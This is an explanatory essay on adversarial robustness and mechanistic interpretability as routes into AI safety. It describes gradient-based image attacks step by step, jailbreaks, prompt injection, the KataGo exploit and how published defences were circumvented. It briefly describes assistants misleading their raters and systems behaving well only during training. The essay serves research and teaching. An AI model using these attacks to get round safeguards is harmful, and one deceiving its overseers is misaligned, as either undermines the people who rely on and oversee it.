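# Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability as Ways into AI Safety: Benchmarks, Case Studies, Funding and Framing

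## Two research fields that brought people into AI safety

Adversarial robustness and mechanistic interpretability are two areas of research on neural networks, the layered mathematical models behind most current AI systems. People have come to AI safety through both. Researchers in adversarial robustness study inputs chosen to make a model fail, and try to build models that still answer them correctly. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. Adversarial robustness began growing quickly around 2014, and mechanistic interpretability around 2020.

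Robustness researchers had a precise definition of an attack, shared metrics, and substantial military and industry funding. Interpretability researchers, by contrast, worked through exploratory case studies, drew much of their funding from people worried about an AI catastrophe, and openly tied their work to that worry. It is hard to establish which of these differences helped newcomers reach work on catastrophic risk and which hindered them, because no study seems to have measured the effect directly.

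### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model get it wrong. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini showed AI safety researchers the usual illustration, a photograph of a tabby cat. An image classifier labelled the original "tabby cat" with 88% confidence. After a change to the pixels that a person can barely see, it labelled the photograph "guacamole" with 99% confidence.

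To find such a change, an attacker adapts the method developers use to train the model. During training, developers measure how wrong the model's answers are (the "loss") and compute a gradient, which tells them how much a small change to each of the model's internal parameters would raise or lower the loss. They adjust all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat this many times. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and computes the gradient for the pixels instead. This shows whether slightly raising or lowering each pixel value would make "guacamole" more probable.

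Athalye, in *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, gives the whole procedure in a few lines of code. The photograph is 299 pixels wide and 299 high with three colour values per pixel, so the attacker has about 268,000 numbers to adjust. The steps are:

1. Start with an exact copy of the cat photograph.
2. Shift the pixel values a little in the direction that raises the probability of "guacamole".
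3. Wherever a value has moved further from the original than a fixed limit ε, bring it back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

If x is the original photograph and x̂ the altered one, the attacker looks for the x̂ that maximises log P(guacamole | x̂) while keeping ‖x − x̂‖∞, the largest change to any single value, no greater than ε. Athalye set ε at 2/255, which is two steps on the 0-to-255 scale that ordinary image files use for each colour. His program printed the loss, which here is minus the logarithm of the probability. Converted to probabilities, the printed figures for "guacamole" are about 1.5% after 10 rounds, 56% after 20, 97% after 30 and just over 99% after 100.

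The attack on that first picture stopped working when Athalye rotated the image by 22.5 degrees. He then searched for a single alteration that would succeed on average over random rotations of up to 45 degrees either way. He found one using a looser limit of 8/255 and 300 rounds, and the classifier called the cat guacamole at the angles where the first attempt had failed.

The limit ε comes from the Lp threat model, a convention under which an attacker may move an input only a small mathematical distance. Whether that convention describes any real danger is a separate question. Carlini said nobody is going to attack anyone by making a model mistake a cat for guacamole, but the example matters because it points to a weakness of machine learning models in general, including in settings where errors do harm. He was also struck by how easy the attack is. Anyone who can train a neural network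 can attack it, whereas security analysts cannot run gradient descent on an ordinary compiled program to find its bugs and have to hunt for them one by one.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, described the phenomenon in deep networks and gave it its name. Attacks on simpler classifiers are older: Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trace the field back to work from 2004 on getting spam past filters. What Szegedy and his co-authors added was a demonstration on the image classifiers that were then setting records. They looked for the smallest change that would make a network give a wrong label of their choosing, and they succeeded on every image they tried, in every network they studied. (The guacamole cat is a later example. In their own picture of the effect, the altered photographs all came out as "ostrich".)

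Two of their results made the discovery hard to dismiss as a curiosity. First, random noise did not have the same effect. When they added so much noise to images of handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, the classifier still got about half right, but it got none of the adversarial images right. Second, the attacks carried over from one network to another. Images altered to defeat one small network caused errors in a differently sized network 20.3% of the time, while random noise of a larger magnitude caused none. Some attacks even worked on networks trained on entirely separate images, so the weakness could hardly be an accident of one training run.

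A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a much faster attack and attributed adversarial examples to the largely linear way in which neural networks process their inputs. A linear model computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so many tiny changes that all push the same way can produce a large change in the total. They argued that this also explains why one attack works on many networks. The faster attack let them produce adversarial examples quickly enough to include in training, which lowered a network's error rate on ordinary handwritten digits.

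After that the literature grew very quickly. Carlini (2018) compiled a reading list for newcomers, and by its last update in November 2019 it pointed to a fuller list of more than 1,000 papers on adversarial examples. In a later talk to safety researchers, he cited more than 9,000 in ten years. The fuller list held 13,697 entries when its updates stopped in September 2025, according to *New pages*, a notice from a Waseda University research group that has since taken over the count.

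### Mechanistic interpretability

The less famous first half of the 2013 paper is about what the parts of a network represent. Researchers had been interpreting individual units in image networks by collecting the pictures that activated each unit most strongly and inferring a meaning, such as "responds to a rounded lower stroke". Szegedy and his co-authors did the same with random combinations of units and got groups of pictures that looked just as coherent. They concluded that the meaning probably lies in the whole space of activations rather than in single units. Interpretability researchers later had the same difficulty interpreting single units.

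Interpretability researchers have something to explain because nobody writes a neural network's behaviour line by line. Developers choose the architecture, the data and the training procedure, and training then sets the parameters. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compares the process to growing a plant, where the gardener controls the conditions but not the exact shape. The finished model consists of billions of numbers, with no explanation of what they do. Amodei describes the long-term aim as something like an MRI scan for AI models.

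Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out from those numbers how the model arrives at its outputs. In early work on images, for example, they studied a unit that responds to cars. They traced its connections and found that it draws on other units that detect wheels, and that it responds to wheels in the lower part of the picture. This partly explains how the network recognises a car, in terms that a person can check. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) breaks the general method into three steps. Researchers divide the network into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, and then test the hypotheses. If a test fails, they change either the division or the hypotheses. The review also sets a demanding standard for success. Researchers understand a network's decision-making when they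 can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

The name comes from Chris Olah, who worked on the subject first at Google and then at OpenAI. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace its first public use to the Circuits thread, a series of articles that Olah and other OpenAI researchers published between March 2020 and April 2021. A "circuit" is a group of connected parts that together perform a function, like the wheel and car units. Olah has said that he wanted a term to set this work apart from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to a model's answer and were the dominant approach in computer vision at the time. By 2020, a number of researchers doubted that such maps were reliable. Amodei dates the early work on vision models from 2014, so the first experiments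 came several years before the name and a recognisable research programme.

In 2021 the focus moved from images to language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Olah, Amodei and others had left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and decided to make interpretability of language models central to the new company's work. One of the first mechanisms they described was the induction head. Given the sequence A B A B A, a language model tends to continue with B. It does this using attention heads, components that pass information between positions in a text. One set of heads locates an earlier A, and another picks up what followed it. The team compared its work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that a separate community of language-processing researchers had been publishing similar analyses since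 about 2016.

The problem from 2013 also returned in language models. Amodei writes that some individual units had a clear meaning, but the vast majority responded to an incoherent mix of words and concepts. He and his colleagues attributed this to what they call superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has units. They used sparse autoencoders, a technique from signal processing, to look for combinations of units that each correspond to one concept. They found over 30 million such combinations in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, which would make the 30 million a small fraction.

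### Alignment, catastrophic risk and the call for more researchers

Alignment means making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, even when those systems are very capable. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) uses a slightly wider definition, in which a system is aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, whether a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm from AI, up to human extinction. The harm could come from misuse, such as someone using an AI system to help make a biological weapon, or from loss of control, if a capable system pursued goals its developers did not intend and they could no longer stop it.

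Burden divides the worry about loss of control into two problems. The first is a fault in the training target. Developers train a system on feedback, which is a stand-in for what they really want, so an assistant that learns to win approval may do so by misleading the people who give it. In the second problem, the target is fine but the system ends up with different goals, and it behaves well in training only because that serves those goals for the time being. Burden adds that nobody yet knows how much of a concern the second problem will be in practice.

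Interpretability and robustness research both bear on these problems. If a system might behave well during tests and badly afterwards, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how it will behave later, and Amodei argues that looking inside the model could provide better evidence. Robustness researchers study the worst case. Carlini argued that if a determined adversary cannot make a model do something, the model will not do it by chance either. His argument covers harmful behaviour that nobody asked for as well as deliberate attacks. But it depends on the adversary having searched thoroughly, and robustness researchers have often found that earlier searches were not thorough enough.

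The safety community here means the researchers, funders and online forums most concerned with catastrophic risk. Many of them have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Burden traces the community's institutions to 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, followed by the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set up at Oxford in 2005. Their early work relied on decision theory and philosophy. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) then reached a much larger audience, around the time deep learning was making it clearer what advanced AI might look like. Burden credits the book and deep learning together with attracting talent and money, and with shifting the field from largely theoretical work towards experiments.

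Experiments need people who can train, test and take apart neural networks. A small community with a background in theory probably did not have enough of them, and this was probably one reason it wanted mainstream machine learning researchers to join. Amodei makes the case explicitly for interpretability. He expects it to become a reliable way of diagnosing problems in advanced models within five to ten years, but thinks that AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He therefore asks for more people to work on it, writing that the chances are better if the whole scientific community takes part. He adds that the work suits universities and independent researchers because it resembles basic science and much of it doesn't need a huge computing budget, and he invites neuroscientists in particular. Amodei was also recruiting for his own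 company, and the essay mentions its open positions, but his argument that time is short does not depend on who makes it.

Carlini, one of the most prominent robustness researchers, warned safety researchers against taking on his field's central task. He told them that the field had spent ten years on one small problem with very little to show for it, and advised them to choose problems that can be solved without first solving adversarial examples. Robustness researchers still had expertise that safety researchers could use, especially about how defences fail.

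### Entry fields, and how to judge them

An entry field is a research area through which people first come to work on AI safety. They may enter it for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk, such as an interesting puzzle, an advisor with funding or a job offer. Three measures help judge how well an entry field brings people into AI safety. They are working definitions for this comparison, not established terms in the literature.

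Reach is the number of people a field attracts. Orientation is how well those people come to understand catastrophic risk and how seriously they take it. Relevance is how much their later work bears on that risk. A field that drew in ten thousand students with a popular contest would have strong reach, but its orientation would be weak if nearly all of them remained unaware that anyone worries about an AI catastrophe.

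A researcher's orientation may also not match the relevance of their work. Someone very worried about catastrophic risk may spend years on a problem that has little to do with it, and safety researchers may come to rely on a method invented by someone with no interest in the subject. Of the three, reach has the clearest evidence, but even that is indirect. The 13,697 entries on Carlini's list are papers rather than people, and many researchers write several. The count also doesn't show what those researchers think about catastrophic risk.

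### The two fields in 2026

Much robustness research has moved from image classifiers to language models. Rando and his co-authors, who work at Anthropic and ETH Zurich, describe the shift in a position paper first circulated in February 2025 and published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The typical attack is now the jailbreak, which is text that gets a language model to produce something its developers meant it to refuse. They think the field has made its own work harder. Success was easy to define for attacks on image classifiers, where a small change to the image had to produce a wrong label. There is no formal definition of a "harmful" answer, so researchers often ask another language model to judge. There is also no natural limit on what the attacker may write.

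The gradient method is also much less effective on text. An attacker can raise a pixel value by 2/255 but can't change a word by a similarly tiny amount, because text is made of separate pieces. Rando and colleagues write that, as a result, human experts still found stronger attacks than automated methods did. The old problem of small changes to images also remains largely unsolved. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) similarly warns that work on language models may repeat the earlier cycle in which researchers propose defences and others later show that they fail. Both are position papers, written to persuade, and predate the models of 2026.

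The move is far from complete. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) studies the type of image network the field began with, more than twelve years after the original discovery. Waseda University's continuation of Carlini's list added 2,806 papers between 15 September 2025 and 1 September 2026. Its entries for August 2026 include attacks on traffic-sign recognition, malware detectors and thermal cameras, as well as jailbreaks and attacks on AI agents that operate phones and robots. The list probably overstates how much of the old kind of work continues, since a program selects papers by their resemblance to the earlier 13,697. The list also includes neighbouring topics such as poisoned training data, so the new total is not strictly comparable with the old one.

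Mechanistic interpretability has become an established research area in companies and universities. Amodei counted teams at several of the major AI companies, a few specialised companies, nonprofits, academics and independent researchers, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in a model by 2027. Sharkey and colleagues, who reviewed the field in January 2025, came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, a number of smaller organisations, and universities including Harvard, MIT, Northeastern and Tel Aviv. They judged that the field was still far from most of its scientific and engineering goals. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many language-processing researchers who had long done similar work have since adopted the "mechanistic" label too, partly because students and funders look for it.

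Interpretability terms have started to appear in robustness research. The August 2026 papers on the Waseda list include *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* and a proposal to trigger a language model's refusals through "safety neurons".

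## Small input changes as a model of danger

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and may do. In most research on adversarial examples, the attacker receives an ordinary image, usually has full access to the classifier, and wants it to give a wrong label. In this setup, called the Lp threat model, the attacker may change the image only slightly, as measured by a mathematical norm. The model gave the field a problem that can be stated in one line, but it is much less clear that it describes a danger.

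### The Lp threat model

Write an image as a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, and let δ be the list of changes the attacker makes to them. The Lp norm measures the size of the change:

‖δ‖p = (|δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + … + |δₙ|^p)^(1/p)

With p = 2, the norm is ordinary straight-line distance. As p grows, the largest change dominates the sum, and in the limit the L∞ norm is that largest change, max |δᵢ|. Some researchers use "L0", which counts how many values changed. An attack is allowed if the norm of δ is at most a fixed limit ε.

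Mathematicians call the set of permitted images a ball around the original. For L∞ the ball is a cube, because each value can independently move up or down by up to ε.

A colour image 32 pixels wide and 32 high has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. A typical limit on the change to each value, which Rando and colleagues use as their example, is 8/255, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale. If the attacker moves every value by the full amount, the L2 size of the change is √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. This is the largest L2 size allowed, equal to the distance from the centre of the cube of permitted changes to a corner.

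The choice of norm affects which changes are allowed. Turning one black pixel white changes three values by 1 each, so the change has an L2 size of √3, or about 1.73. An L2 limit of 1.74 would allow it, but the L∞ limit of 8/255 would not, because each of the three values changes by almost 32 times that limit.

Each of the 3,072 values in a small photograph can take up to 17 settings within the limit. This permits up to 17^3,072 images, a number with about 3,780 digits. Nobody can check them all, so attackers search with gradients.

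### Adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this rule into a training objective. In ordinary training, developers look for parameters θ that make the average loss small. Mądry and his co-authors let an attacker alter each input before they measure the loss:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

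Here x is an image, y its correct label, L the loss and S the set of permitted changes. The inner "max" finds the permitted change that most increases the loss on one image. E averages these worst losses over the images the model is likely to receive, and the outer "min" chooses the parameters that make this average as small as possible. If developers could reduce it almost to zero, no permitted change would fool the model, however an attacker found it. Earlier defences had mostly targeted particular known attacks.

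In practice, developers approximate the objective by attacking the model throughout its training:

1. Take a batch of training images.
2. For each image, search the ball for a change that raises the loss.
3. Keep the original, correct labels, and compute the loss on the altered images.
4. Adjust the parameters to lower that loss, then go on to the next batch.

The search in step 2 repeats the update

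xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sgn(∇ₓL) )

where ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, sgn keeps only whether each value should go up or down, α is the step size, and Π brings any value that has gone too far back to the limit. This is projected gradient descent. Athalye's attack on the cat photograph worked in much the same way, except that he pushed the image towards one chosen wrong label. The faster attack from 2014 takes a single step of size ε.

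The guarantee depends on finding the true maximum in step 2, but a gradient search can stop at a local peak. To test how much this mattered, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different places, but the losses there were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. They accepted that isolated higher peaks might exist, so the result was good experimental support but not a proof.

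Their best network for handwritten digits kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, accuracy was 46%. They described resistance to well-defined attacks as a stepping stone and left fuller measures of visual similarity to future research.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule that a change must be small under an Lp norm excludes an attacker who supplies a different image or moves the whole picture sideways by a pixel. A person would hardly notice the shift, but pixel values change sharply wherever a dark area meets a light one, so for most images the change is large under any Lp norm. Two altered images can also be equally far from the original in L2 distance while one looks almost untouched and the other plainly damaged.

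Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made the best-known case against the rule in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They argued that papers on defences had mostly been about "abstract, toy games" with no connection to a specific security concern. They were criticizing papers that claimed to improve security, and did not object to studying small changes for other reasons.

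They proposed describing attackers more realistically, including whether an attacker needs one particular error or any error will do, and how much the attacker knows about the model. They also asked whether the defender has to prepare for every future attack or whether the two sides can keep responding to each other, as spammers and spam filters do. Their most useful distinction is about what the attacker may submit.

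| What the attacker may submit | Example from Gilmer and colleagues |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes nobody could detect | They found no convincing example |
| A given input, with any change that preserves its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped or re-filmed to get past a copyright detector |
| Any input that would not arouse suspicion | A disguise that gets a banned person past face-recognition cameras and guards |
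| Any input that carries the required content | Spam that still advertises something, or malware that still runs |
| Anything at all | An attempt to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The Lp rule comes closest to the top row. Gilmer and his co-authors looked for a real product or service that an attacker could defeat only with an undetectable change, and found none. Attackers might benefit from subtlety, but they could usually succeed without it.

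The example researchers cited most often was a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. An attacker who wants a crash can instead knock the sign over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and always prevents the classifier from reading it. The car's designers have to deal with missing signs anyway, because some blow down in the wind.

Gilmer and colleagues also described an attacker who changes nothing and hopes the classifier gets the next image wrong. Many defences made this attacker more successful, because they lowered accuracy on ordinary images.

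They then tested the handwritten-digit network that Mądry's group had trained, the best defence available under the standard rule. They changed only the background of each image. A person could still read every digit, but the network's accuracy fell to zero. In a simpler attack, they drew a line across the image at a random angle and needed a median of six attempts to cause an error. These failures show how little protection extends beyond the ball, but they do not refute the result of Mądry's group, which had never claimed protection against such changes.

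Ian Goodfellow, who had helped to establish the small-change problem in 2014, co-wrote the paper but disagreed with parts of it. His co-authors thought that a defence which causes more ordinary errors should count as less secure. Goodfellow replied that an attacker cares about whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models, even if they make up a tiny share of all possible inputs. He wanted researchers to estimate how often a model would face an attacker. In one comparison the paper reproduces, a defended model was the better choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. He also defended small-change research as basic science that might be relevant to security later.

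Catherine Olsson made the point more generally in *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019). She thought machine learning experts usually knew the difference between the two, while journalists and policy people often missed it. The guacamole cat is an unsolved research problem even though nobody would use it as an attack.

Despite this criticism, the vast majority of work on image classifiers stayed with the Lp ball, though some researchers studied attackers with fewer restrictions, according to Rando, Zhang and colleagues in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, the 2025 workshop version of their position paper.

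### The argument for a link to catastrophic risk

In OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), the company's researchers called adversarial examples "a concrete problem in AI safety" that people could work on in the short term. Supporters of this view seldom spell out how a cat photograph leads to catastrophic risk, but the reasoning seems to go roughly like this:

1. Small input changes expose the worst a model can do.
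2. With very capable systems, the worst case is what matters.
3. So people who work on small input changes are learning to deal with the dangerous case.

Each step is partly right.

### Small changes and the worst case

Olsson argues in *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* that a single adversarial example disproves a claim of perfect reliability. If a system is safe only as long as its classifier never makes an obvious mistake, the ease of finding adversarial examples proves that the system is unsafe. This argument doesn't require a realistic attacker.

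In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini argues that if a determined adversary can't make a system fail, chance won't either. He therefore uses the adversary to estimate the system's true worst case.

But the estimate covers only the inputs the adversary was allowed to try. A network that withstands every change of up to 8/255 may still fail on a rotated picture, and Mądry's digit network did fail once the background changed. Rando and colleagues call robustness inside the ball necessary but not sufficient. It is necessary because an attacker with more freedom can still make small changes, so a model that fails inside the ball also fails under looser rules.

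For some attackers, even the "necessary" part is doubtful. Carlini writes in his slides *2021 attacks that matter* (2021) that for malware "Lp perturbations don't matter". A malware author can rewrite the whole program as long as it still works, and has no reason to keep it close to an earlier version.

The usual score is also only partly a worst-case measure, because it takes the worst change for each image and then averages over images. A model can therefore score well overall while failing on nearly every image of one kind. Gilmer and his co-authors add that computing the exact score is NP-hard, which means no known method does it efficiently in every case. Researchers instead report the worst change they found, and weak searches are one reason so many published defences later failed.

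### The worst case in powerful systems

Gilmer and his co-authors describe adversarial robustness as an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once someone optimises for it. Many people who work on alignment find the comparison natural because the feedback developers use in training is also an imperfect measure of what they want.

One objection, from the safety community's forums, is that Goodhart's law involves no adversary. Someone who attacks a classifier picks the input it handles worst, whereas a system that optimises a measure picks whatever scores highest, whether or not that score is accurate. On this view the two problems have little in common, except that every model does badly on some inputs and a strong search tends to reach unusual ones.

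According to the same objection, fully solving adversarial examples would mean achieving perfect accuracy. Suppose a classifier is right 99% of the time, and an attacker has another that is right 99.9% of the time and makes unrelated errors. When the two disagree, the first is wrong about ten times in eleven, so the attacker can find its errors by looking for disagreements. The classifier would be safe from this attack only if it made no errors.

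This is correct if an attacker may submit anything. It doesn't follow under the Lp rule, where the model only has to keep the right label close to ordinary images and may be wrong elsewhere. But the two cases may differ little. Gilmer and colleagues cite their earlier work on an artificial dataset, where an adversary could reliably find errors even though the model misclassified fewer than one in 100 million ordinary inputs. Nobody had shown the same for real photographs.

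*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by researchers at the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, gives a better answer to the point about the missing adversary. Most plans for aligning a powerful system use other models as helpers. For example, developers might train a helper to predict how people would rate an answer, then train the main system to produce answers that the helper rates highly. If the helper has blind spots, this training rewards the main system for finding them, even if nobody intends it. The FAR.AI researchers write that the "adversary" may be a fairly stupid optimisation process, such as the gradient descent used in training.

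The researchers estimated, rather than measured, how dangerous each plan would be, and their ratings differed a lot. They rated the danger high where the helper supplies the training signal, as in the example above. They rated it low to medium where the main system only imitates human demonstrations, or where the helper is an auditing tool, such as an interpretability method that inspects the finished system. The main system has less reason and less opportunity to exploit an auditing tool, although some pressure to do so returns if developers keep retraining until the audit finds no problems.

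An attack on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, is striking evidence that great skill doesn't remove such weaknesses. FAR.AI researchers and their colleagues trained an opponent that won 97% of games against a superhuman version of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power that went into training KataGo. They picked Go because they expected a program trained to withstand opponents to be unusually hard to exploit. Letting KataGo search further ahead made it harder to beat but didn't remove the weakness.

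This experiment supports the argument about catastrophic risk much better than the guacamole cat does, because the system was superhuman at its task and still performed terribly in the worst case. The attack also used only legal moves, rather than perturbations confined to an Lp ball.

The FAR.AI researchers put the chance of solving adversarial robustness before AI transforms the world at 20%, of solving it afterwards at 45%, and of never solving it at 35%. By "solved" they meant only that nobody could in practice exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, a much lower standard than perfect accuracy. They did not conclude that many more people should work on defences, because robustness already had plenty of attention and had made modest progress. They were more excited about alignment methods that would still work when some of the models involved have weaknesses. They also thought that a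 deployed system which is aligned but exploitable would not necessarily be dangerous.

Misuse is another reason to care about the worst case. Suppose a model knows enough to help someone make a biological weapon, and only its training to refuse prevents it from helping. A single successful attack could then be enough to cause serious harm, even if the model behaves well in millions of other conversations. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but they think this is mostly progress in the average case and that worst-case security has barely improved. They also think rare successful attacks become more serious as models become more capable.

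Like a car designer planning for the missing stop sign, developers can make sure that one error does not lead directly to disaster by putting filters and monitoring around the model. Rando and his co-authors agree that such layers protect users, but they worry that complicated and partly secret defences are very hard for outsiders to test.

The worst case matters most when a failure would be irreversible and nothing else would catch it. That could well be true of some powerful systems but isn't true of most image classifiers, which is one reason the original problem didn't seem very dangerous.

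### What people learn from the problem

No one seems to have directly measured whether work on small input changes prepares people for the dangerous case, so any answer has to be inferred from the work itself.

Some of the habits learned in research on small input changes are clearly useful. A researcher who proposes a defence has to say in advance what the attacker may do, test the defence with attacks tailored to its design, and be suspicious of good results. Someone who later tests whether a language model will refuse dangerous requests needs all of these habits.

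The objective, however, contains an image, a label, a limit and a loss, but no term for harm. A student can improve the result for years without asking who would attack the system or what harm a failure would do. Gilmer and colleagues found that papers on defences often cited security as their motive, but only occasionally mentioned real examples and almost never discussed them at length. They knew of no applied work under the standard rules that aimed to secure a real system. If the published papers reflect what students practised, most students got little training in thinking about consequences.

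The technical results did not transfer well either. Goodfellow and his co-authors had intended the small-change problem as a toy problem whose solution would carry over to others. Four years later, Gilmer and colleagues observed that the best methods optimised the score directly and seemed not to work against other kinds of attack. They concluded from the number of papers that rules researchers can quantify make follow-up work easy, and that someone has to say clearly where those rules stop applying. As a way into AI safety, the rule probably helped reach more researchers but did little to orient them.

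*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, lists other good reasons to do the research, including security and the gap between people and machines. A classifier that beats people on ordinary images can do far worse under attack than the most uninformed person. The guide treats robustness as a measure of progress separate from ordinary performance. A researcher with that motive may do excellent science and still have no particular view about catastrophic risk.

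In his 2021 slides, Carlini, a leading researcher in the field, urged colleagues to move on to attacking systems that people actually use, such as content filters, malware detectors and ad blockers, where the attacker doesn't know the model and can make very few test queries. He also wrote that he didn't care whether a defence was robust, as long as the field learned something new from it.

### How language models changed the match

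The danger is easier to see with language models than with image classifiers, where it was rather implausible, but the problem has lost most of its earlier precision.

Restricting attacks to a small ball around the original input made sense for images because the right answer depends on the input. If an attacker replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and the classifier answers "dog", that answer is correct. Researchers therefore needed a limit that kept the picture essentially the same. But a language model should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the user types, so there is no original input that an attack must stay close to.

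Attackers who can download a language model can also retrain it, and some researchers now try to build models that resist this. Allowing retraining in the image setting would have made the problem pointless, because an attacker could just teach the classifier to be wrong. Defenses against retraining are also much harder to test. Rando and colleagues point out that a tester has to search over changes to the model's parameters as well as its input, and the parameter space often has about 1,000 times as many dimensions as the input space.

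It has become hard to measure whether attacks and defences succeed. Many tests count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. When a second model acts as judge, an attack may fool the judge as well. A defence that includes a filter very like the judge may get a nearly perfect score without stopping the attacks that the judge misses. A model that refuses everything is rated perfectly safe by such measures, even though it is useless. Companies also change their models without announcing it, so two research groups may be testing different systems.

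Tests of prompt injection retain some precision. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page, hoping the agent will follow them. If the aim is to make the agent send an email, a tester can check whether the email went out. The harm is realistic and the outcome is fairly clear, though there is still no limit on what the attacker may write.

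Rando and his co-authors consider the reply that this difficulty is good news, because the field may have moved from a toy problem to the real one. Researchers could have defined a text equivalent of the ball of allowed image changes, for example by limiting attacks to a short passage of fixed length, but they largely chose not to. Another reply is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, since the model only has to avoid certain outputs altogether and doesn't have to give the right label in every context. The authors answer that people can express the same dangerous knowledge in many ways and can break a harmful request into harmless-looking questions.

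They recommend keeping two kinds of work separate. Exposing a serious weakness in a real system is valuable even if nobody can define "harmful" exactly, but research aimed at scientific understanding should address a narrow, formal problem, as the Lp research did. They ask authors to state which kind of work they are doing, which would have answered much of the complaint that Gilmer and his colleagues made in 2018.

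Newcomers who work on jailbreaks meet the question of serious harm in the problem statement, which hardly ever happened when the task was to make an image classifier mistake a cat for guacamole. But they may find it very hard to tell whether a defence is any good. When someone asked in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* whether text would be easier to defend than images, Carlini said it might be, because a text offers far fewer possibilities than a million continuous pixel values. But he worried that nobody would know. He could tell within two days whether a new defence for an image classifier worked, and he didn't think anyone in the world could do that for a language model.

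## Leaderboards and robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still labels correctly when an attacker may make any permitted change to them. For a model f and N test images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, the formula is

robust accuracy = (1/N) × Σᵢ min over δ in S of 1[ f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ ]

S is the set of permitted changes, usually an Lp ball. The bracketed term equals 1 if the model gives the right label and 0 otherwise. Because of the "min", an image counts as wrong if any permitted change makes the model mislabel it. CIFAR-10, the collection of small colour photographs that Mądry's group used, has 10,000 test images. If a model labels 9,368 of them correctly before an attack and 7,371 under attack, its ordinary accuracy is 93.68% and its robust accuracy is 73.71%.

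Researchers can't compute the exact robust accuracy of a large network, so they count the images it still classifies correctly under an attack. This gives only an upper bound, because a stronger attack might have caused more errors. That mattered a great deal because the people who ran the attack had often invented the defence themselves.

Some researchers instead prove a lower bound on robust accuracy. For one network, the proof guarantees 32.24% and the best attacks leave it at 32.64%, so the true figure lies between the two. But the network labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. For most networks, the provable bound is far too low to be much use for comparison.

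### How published defences failed

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) whose creators claimed they could withstand an attacker who knows the whole model. Seven relied on what the three researchers called obfuscated gradients. Such a defence makes the gradient useless for finding the model's errors but leaves the errors in place, and attackers can get around it.

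*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives a simple example. A classifier computes a score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 doesn't change any prediction, because the highest score is still the highest. But the probability of the top label is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and the attacker can no longer tell which way to move the pixels. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence with this property. The gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, and the usual attack was ineffective. Dividing the scores by a constant was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of the defence's robustness.

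Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed to break a particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes this as standard practice by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, although the inventors of each had already tried to attack it adaptively. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

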